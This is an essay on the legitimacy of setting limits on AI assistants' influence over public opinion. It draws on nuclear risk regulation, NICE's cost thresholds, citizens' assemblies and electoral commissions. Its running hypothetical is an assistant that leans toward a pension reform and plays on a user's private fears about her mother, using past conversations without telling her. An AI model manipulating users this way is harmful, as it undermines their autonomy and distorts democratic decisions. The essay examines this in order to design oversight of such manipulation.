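A decision can be legitimate without being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on public health ethics, uses the example of a "not guilty" verdict. Someone may be sure the defendant is guilty and still accept the verdict, because the court had the authority to decide and held a fair trial.

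Consent is the most obvious source of legitimacy, but it is unworkable for a shift in a referendum. If the assistant had asked Ruth whether it could use her mother's poverty to persuade her, she could have refused. A referendum result, however, binds people who have never used the assistant, and requiring everyone's agreement would give every citizen a veto. HSE said much the same about dams and reactors, where the people who bear a risk no longer decide for themselves once society regulates it.

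A fair procedure can substitute for consent. Such a procedure gives everyone a hearing, applies the same rules to all, and lets the losers appeal. The philosopher David Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair, but nobody would set a safety limit that way. People also want a procedure that tends to reach good answers.

John Rawls held that officials should justify important decisions with reasons that citizens of different religions and politics could accept. By this test, officials could defend a limit of half a point because referendums are sometimes that close, but not because the reform is a good idea. The arguments of both board members would also pass, so the test can't be used to choose between good reasons.

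A decision may also earn acceptance through its results, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called output legitimacy. This works for bridges, since everyone can see whether they stand. It is harder to apply to a limit on influence, because the people whose minds were changed may be content, and the country may never find out that the limit was too loose.

### Experts, politicians, affected people and developers

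The case for letting experts set the limit is that they understand the numbers. In a study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths each year. The League's members knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they also cared about dread, lack of control and the chance of a catastrophe. Those concerns are reasonable, and expertise in counting deaths doesn't help anyone decide how much weight to give them.

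The risk analysis pioneer Chauncey Starr thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends once the risk has been quantified. Khlaaf and Myers West report that he saw leaving the decision to experts as a sign of autocracy. In 1992, HSE described experts who thought the subject too hard for ordinary people, or who feared that discussing it would provoke objections to things that didn't concern anyone. HSE disagreed because many people were clearly concerned.

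Elected politicians can weigh a limit against the country's other priorities, and voters can remove them. The main objection is that politicians can have a stake in where the limit is set. This is a bigger problem for limits on influencing opinion than for safety limits, because every politician depends on public opinion, while hardly any gains votes from a leaking reactor. For example, a government that supports the pension reform would have to decide whether an assistant that leans towards the reform leans too far.

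People who have suffered a harm know things about it that others miss. Ruth, for example, could tell a regulator more about being steered through fear than most researchers could. But affected groups also have interests to defend. *Patient and public involvement*, a paper on health policy, therefore distinguishes patients from members of the general public, who can act more like jurors because they have no strong stake in the outcome. Few people lack a strong stake in pensions, since the young pay for them and the old collect them. Elections affect everyone, so a regulator that asked "the affected" would mostly hear from whoever was best organised.

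Developers have the usage logs, and only they can change a model before anyone uses it. But they also profit when people rely on their products. In a 2025 Swiss survey by the EPFL AI Center, 10% of respondents trusted technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities and 42% for the Swiss authorities.

Developers set most of the limits, partly because governments haven't. Raman and colleagues recount that at the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they too meant to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit, in February 2025, produced no thresholds.

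### The Sizewell B inquiry

In *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (1986), the barrister Sir Frank Layfield concluded that people had too little information to understand what nuclear safety rules were based on, and that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". From 1983 to 1985 he had led the public inquiry into an application by the Central Electricity Generating Board, Britain's state electricity company, to build the country's first pressurised water reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk.

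Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, starting with a document that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on. HSE published the first version in February 1988 and, that November, all the comments it had received. A second inquiry, under Michael Barnes, then examined the figures in public while considering another reactor, at Hinkley Point. Barnes proposed stricter limits, and HSE responded to him in the 1992 version of its document.

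Barnes had suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE refused to make this a standard because the average depends on who counts as a worker. If 100 people each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, a company can reach that average by including 400 office staff who face none. For members of the public, Barnes wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE kept its maximum of 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could meet it.

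This was a good exchange because HSE had published a specific number with its reasons, so Barnes could challenge it and HSE had to explain why it disagreed. A regulator could do the same for the pension assistant by publishing a draft limit of half a point and replying publicly to those who wanted a tenth.

The figures came too late for Sizewell B, the reactor that prompted them. The government approved it in March 1987, and that December, according to Hansard (1987), HSE was still planning to publish its discussion document in the new year. HSE officials wrote both versions of the document with expert advice, and the public could only comment. HSE left it to "Parliament and the public" to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks, but Parliament never voted on the figures.

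### Accountability for reasonableness

Health services face a similar problem whenever they refuse to pay for a treatment. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a procedure for making such decisions, called accountability for reasonableness. They assumed that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains. People may agree, for instance, that the sickest patients deserve some priority without agreeing how much. According to Badano (2018), Daniels drew on Rawls's idea that when no independent standard determines the right answer, the outcome of a fair process is just.

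The process has to meet four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the decision-maker publishes both the decision and the grounds for it.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people would agree that those grounds matter to the question.
- **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

The best-known test is Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. NICE compares a treatment's cost with the health it brings, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health. Charlton (2019), in *NICE and Fair?*, traced the rules through 32 policy documents and interviewed eight people who had worked with NICE or watched it closely.

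| Year | Treatments | Usual limit per QALY | How the figure arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Most | £20,000–£30,000 | NICE's own manual |
| 2009 | Drugs that extend life for the terminally ill | £50,000 | A change of rules after protests over rejected cancer drugs |
| 2017 | Drugs for very rare diseases | £100,000, and up to £300,000 for the largest gains | NICE's manual, with no stated basis |
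| 2026 | Most | £25,000–£35,000 | A trade agreement with the United States |

Measurement could almost have set the limit on what the NHS pays for new drugs. The economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS gains an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spends on existing care. If so, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY takes more than two QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. NICE left its cost-effectiveness range unchanged. The estimate would settle the limit only if everyone wanted the NHS to produce as much health as possible, but people also want it to rescue the dying and reward the development of new drugs.

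Some of the most important choices look technical. NICE used to discount future health by 3.5% a year, so a year of life 50 years from now counted for about 18% of a year today. This almost led NICE to reject a drug for a bone cancer that affects children, because most of the drug's benefit lay decades ahead. After public criticism, NICE allowed a rate of 1.5% in such cases, so that the same future year counts for about 47%. It asked its panel of citizens about the change several months later.

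NICE set up that panel, the Citizens Council, in 2002 after conceding that it had no particular legitimacy to decide the social values of the people it served. The members, chosen to represent the public, met once or twice a year to discuss moral questions, and their answers shaped a list of 13 principles that NICE published in 2005. NICE didn't always follow the Council's advice. When most members favoured exceptions to save people in immediate danger of death, NICE declined to adopt such a rule because other patients would lose out. That may have been right, and at least NICE explained its decision. The Council has not met since 2015.

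More specific rules took its place. They make decisions more consistent, but one of Charlton's interviewees said they had turned much of a committee's work into a "rubber stamping exercise". The rules are also hard to find. NICE's decision to ignore a treatment's effect on economic productivity, a large value judgement, appeared 45 pages into a 95-page manual. NICE replaced its statement of principles in 2020. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) reports that 45% of the new text describes procedure, compared with about 15% of the old one, and that it says little about the special limits that settle many of the hardest cases. NICE therefore fails its own test of publicity.

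Appeal and enforcement have worked better. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had treated a drug company unfairly by refusing to release a working copy of the spreadsheet model behind a decision on Alzheimer's drugs. If a regulator limited opinion shifts, an AI developer and its critics would surely want copies of the models used by the regulator and the developer, respectively.

Other health systems have only partly met the conditions. In Ontario, *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* found that a programme to shorten waiting times based its decisions on evidence and consulted many professionals but no members of the public, so nobody could tell whether the public would have found the same reasons relevant. In 2008, South Korea's national health insurer did try a citizens' jury modelled on the framework, according to *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for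 Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service*.

A fair process can still reach an unjust result. *Moral and Social Values in Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* points out that a community may sincerely hold racist or misogynistic values, and that correcting its factual mistakes won't remove them. A jury could, for example, tolerate manipulation as long as its targets were immigrants. Some protections for individuals therefore have to apply whatever the jury decides.

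### When ministers took over the number

The power to set NICE's limit has since moved to elected politicians. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, by the health economics research group OHE, explains that the UK agreed to raise the limit as part of a trade agreement that promised no tariffs on British medicines sold in the United States. OHE asked whether any evidence lay behind the new range. A five-week consultation on giving the health secretary the power to set the limit opened on 9 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*. The regulations took effect on 24 March 2026 and also removed NICE's duty to consult on procedural changes that follow from a minister's direction (UK government, 2026).

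The government's argument was that the power would increase "democratic control and accountability"‌.

The UK government said in an impact assessment that ministers could move NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold up or down to support their other objectives. NICE accepted the principle on the grounds that taxpayers fund the NHS and an elected government should decide how much it spends. But 57% of the 203 respondents to the consultation disagreed with the proposed scope of the power, and many of those opposed any such power, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026). The chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate the UK-US pharmaceutical deal, as pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* reported, and Dearden (2026) announced a court challenge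 in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*.

The government has a democratic mandate that NICE's experts lack. But a minister who settles a health limit in tariff talks does so for reasons that have nothing to do with patients, so the decision does badly on relevance even if it does well on accountability to voters. A limit on AI influence would face the same pressure. The United States has already complained about the EU's digital rules in trade talks.

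### Letting analysis and discussion take turns

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, criticised the usual practice of having scientists estimate a risk and officials then explain it to the public. By the time the public heard about the risk, the scientists had already decided which harms to count, so people who cared about another harm could only complain. The committee wanted analysis and deliberation to alternate, with the people affected involved from the start.

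For the pension assistant, a group of citizens, developers and researchers might first agree that they worry more about close referendums than about average opinion. The researchers would then measure the lean and perhaps find that it is twice as strong among people over 60. The group would discuss whether that matters and might ask how long the effect lasts, which the researchers would then study. The group would propose a number only after a few such rounds.

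Alaska tried something similar after the Exxon Valdez spill. The oil companies and a citizens' council formed after the spill had each relied on their own studies of tanker safety, and neither side believed the other's. They then paid for one study together, with a joint steering committee that included government agencies, and finished it in 1996. George Busenberg, who studied the dispute, found that both sides accepted the results. They trusted the study because they had helped choose its assumptions.

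The study was slow, however, and the tankers stayed much the same while it went on. An AI model may be off the market before such a group finishes. The group would do better to choose the endpoint, the baseline and the maximum once, for all models, and leave the testing of each release to technicians. A later review for the National Research Council, published in 2008, concluded that public participation usually improves decisions when officials run it well, but that it can do more harm than good when run badly.

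### What citizens have said about AI

The fullest recent example comes from French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes 40 people who met for four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend. The organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery, so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education and politics.

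The lottery corrected some of the bias that volunteering introduced. People with a higher-education degree made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, but 37.5% of the final group. The lottery could do little to correct for the absence of the 6,266 people who never replied, who may be less interested in AI or less willing to answer questionnaires.

On the first day, the members heard from experts and two Swiss parliamentarians, and over the next two days they chose their own priorities. On the last day they wrote and voted on 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit good practice, a label for human-made work, and help for people who become dependent on AI. They also opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. By the end, the members on average viewed AI significantly more favourably.

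None of the 20 proposals states how much dependence or influence is too much. The organisers had asked an open question about AI in general, and four days is a short time to answer it. An assembly asked to set a limit needs a narrower task, such as choosing between half a point and a tenth of a point after being told the likely consequences of each.

Attitudes may have changed because people learned that AI is less alarming than they thought, or because they enjoyed themselves. The EPFL AI Center may also have influenced them, since it organised the assembly, helped to fund it and supplied its main speaker. The members rated the organisers as highly neutral, but people would say that after either a fair briefing or a subtly biased one. As with the weekend debate in the pension example, the result can't serve as a neutral baseline until somebody has checked who chose the speakers.

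Nobody has promised to act on the Swiss proposals, which the organisers call a basis for further reflection. The situation in Ireland is similar so far. A jury of 24 people, which the patient organisation IPPOSI convened between September and December 2024, called for strong regulation of AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice chair was still urging the government to set up the assembly, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland has connected an assembly to a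 decision before, when its assembly on abortion led to the 2018 referendum.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders in spring 2026. The meeting was not itself a citizens' assembly, but it recommended one for the wider public.

A deliberative poll is larger and easier to analyse. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. In October 2023 Stanford University and Meta ran one on chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought a chatbot should be able to use past conversations to improve its answers, provided that users know about it. Ruth's case is similar, and her assistant would break this condition because it used past conversations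 without telling her why her mother kept coming up.

Companies have occasionally acted on such exercises. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI system, and trained an experimental model on the result. It also took one idea from the process, that the model should be accessible to people with disabilities, and added it to the principles for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic chose which idea to keep, and the participants had no way to appeal.

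### Asking a distorted public about distortion

If AI assistants change what people think, they may also change what people think about AI assistants. After years of friendly conversations with them, a public that would have set the limit at a tenth of a point might set it at half a point and believe it had chosen freely.

Taken to its extreme, the objection would rule out every democratic decision, since all opinions have been influenced by something. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this reply in 1961 to Galbraith's argument that desires created by advertising matter less. Hayek pointed out that nobody is born wanting to read novels, and that literature is no less valuable for that. The objection should depend on whether people can still consider the case for a stricter limit, and most influence leaves them able to do so. An assistant that gives slanted answers about pensions probably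 has little effect on its users' views about slant. Slanted answers about AI regulation are more worrying, as are users who ask the assistant how to vote on the limit.

The size of the group matters too. Suppose the country is evenly divided between a loose limit and a strict one, and assistants shift opinion by 1 point towards the loose one. A referendum with millions of voters would almost certainly choose the loose limit. A randomly drawn jury of 41 would choose it about 55% of the time, against 50% without the shift. The jury resists a small distortion only because its verdict depends heavily on who is drawn, which is not much of an advantage. It gives no protection against a large distortion. If 70% of the population came to favour the loose limit, the jury would choose it more than 99% of the time.

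A regulator could test for the problem by recruiting volunteers, paying a random half of them to stop using AI assistants for two months, and then asking separate juries from each half to set the limit. Economists have already paid people to leave Facebook in similar experiments. Similar verdicts from the two groups would be reassuring. If the users' juries were much more lenient, the regulator would know roughly how far to discount their verdicts, though two months may not undo several years of habit. The Swiss assembly worked without AI for its four days, but this did not remove any influence from members' earlier use.

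People can also set a limit before they depend on what it restricts. Britain did this with embryo research. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists keep no human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Committee members disagreed deeply about the harm, which could not be counted in money or in deaths that everyone recognised. They had a biological reason for the limit, because the first trace of the body's axis appears at about 14 days, but Warnock knew that other limits were defensible. She liked this one partly because everyone can count to 14. Parliament made it law in 1990, long before anyone could keep an embryo alive for that long, so no laboratory yet depended on a later limit.

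### The power to limit influence

Letting the state decide how far an assistant may move opinion, and from what starting point, gives it a dangerous power. A government that favours the pension reform can call a balanced assistant biased against the reform and order the company to correct the assistant.

Governments have used weaker powers against their opponents and critics. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial issues and give contrasting views. The rule sounded neutral, but an official in the Kennedy administration later admitted that Democrats had used it to harass right-wing radio stations, which found it cheaper to drop political programmes than to answer complaints. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets ministers order people to post corrections, and many of the first orders went to opposition politicians and critics of the government.

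The same is happening with AI. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral, and his order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. The two systems differ enormously, and the American order covers only what the government buys, but in both the government decides what counts as neutral output.

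American courts would probably strike down a general limit on how far an AI assistant may lean to one side. In 2024 the Supreme Court wrote in a social media case that it is no job for government to "un-bias" private expression. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers count as expression. In 2025 a federal judge declined to rule that they do at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. European law gives states more room, but the danger of letting a government set such a limit doesn't depend on the constitution.

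#### Rules about methods

The usual answer is to restrict how an assistant influences people, without restricting the views it expresses. A ban on exploiting a user's private fears would protect Ruth just as well if the assistant supported the reform as if it opposed it. Officials would have little opportunity to favour a side, except in choosing which companies to investigate.

Such a ban misses an accidental lean like the pension assistant's, but a regulator can at least use a symmetrical test. Testers ask for the best case for the reform and then the best case against it, and compare the length and quality of the answers and how willingly the assistant gives them. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, graded by its own model, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Testers don't have to decide which side is right, but someone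 has to decide which questions have two sides, because giving equal treatment to the claims that smoking is harmful and that it is harmless would itself be a distortion.

Campaign spending caps are another limit that ignores content. Britain restricts how much influence parties can have by capping what they spend, which is easy to measure. The US Supreme Court rejected such caps in 1976, ruling that the government may not restrict some people's speech to give others relatively more influence. Governments can also abuse a cap. In 2023 British ministers raised theirs by about 80%, and critics complained that this would help whichever party had the richest donors.

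#### An independent body

Britain's Electoral Commission already judges whether the wording of a referendum question distorts people's answers, without judging their opinions. The Scottish government wanted to ask voters in 2014, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Commission tested the question on members of the public, found that "Do you agree" nudged people towards yes, and recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" The Scottish government adopted the new wording, and both campaigns accepted it. In 2015 the Commission advised against a yes-or-no question on membership of the European Union, and Parliament changed it to a choice between remaining and leaving.

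A regulator of assistants would do something similar with a slanted answer. The Commission's approach worked partly because it had a narrow task and could give its reasons in terms that both sides accepted. Badano argues more generally that an agency can reason in public only while it has a small, connected set of aims, and he criticises a reform that gave NICE a looser set. A body that had to protect opinion, promote innovation and support national security could justify almost any limit by changing which aim it emphasised.

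A body's independence depends on who appoints its members and who can give them orders. A 2022 law, passed over the Electoral Commission's objections, allowed British ministers to issue a policy statement that the Commission must take into account. In 2023 India's parliament replaced the chief justice with a government minister on the panel that selects election commissioners. HSE's decisions on individual cases were better protected. Its parent commission included people nominated by employers, workers and local councils, and the law barred that commission from telling HSE whether to license a particular plant. A similar rule could let Parliament set the national limit on AI influence while preventing ministers from deciding whether a given assistant has breached it.

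New bodies also need skills that old ones lack. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that American agencies still rest on foundations nearly a century old, struggle with the information economy, and need rebuilding. An electoral commission knows how to test a ballot question that is the same for everyone, but it would need engineers and access to the companies' systems to test an AI assistant whose answers differ from one user to the next.

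#### Published reasons and review dates

Published reasons help people notice when a government is bending a limit. People can test a reason by reversing the case. If officials would tolerate a half-point lean towards the pension reform but not the same lean against it, their reason concerns pensions rather than distortion. Publication does little by itself when a government doesn't mind being caught, so the enforcement condition requires that courts be able to strike the decision down.

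Without fixed review dates, limits can become stricter or looser without anyone deciding to change them. NICE's range stayed at £20,000 to £30,000 from 2004 until 2026 while prices rose by more than 70%, so the limit fell by about two-fifths in real terms. A limit on the influence of each new release would instead allow more total influence as companies released models more often.

A review also gives people who have been influenced in the meantime a chance to relax the rule, as the hikers who replaced those who hated crowds might have done. Reviewers should therefore start from the original reasons for the limit and compare opinion with the original baseline. Anyone who wants a looser limit should have to show which reason no longer holds. Britain's embryo regulator did roughly this in 2024, when it proposed extending the 14-day limit to 28 days because scientists had become able to learn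 something from the extra time. The decision still belongs to Parliament.

The review should take place early in a government's term, because a government close to an election has the most to gain from changing the rules on influence.
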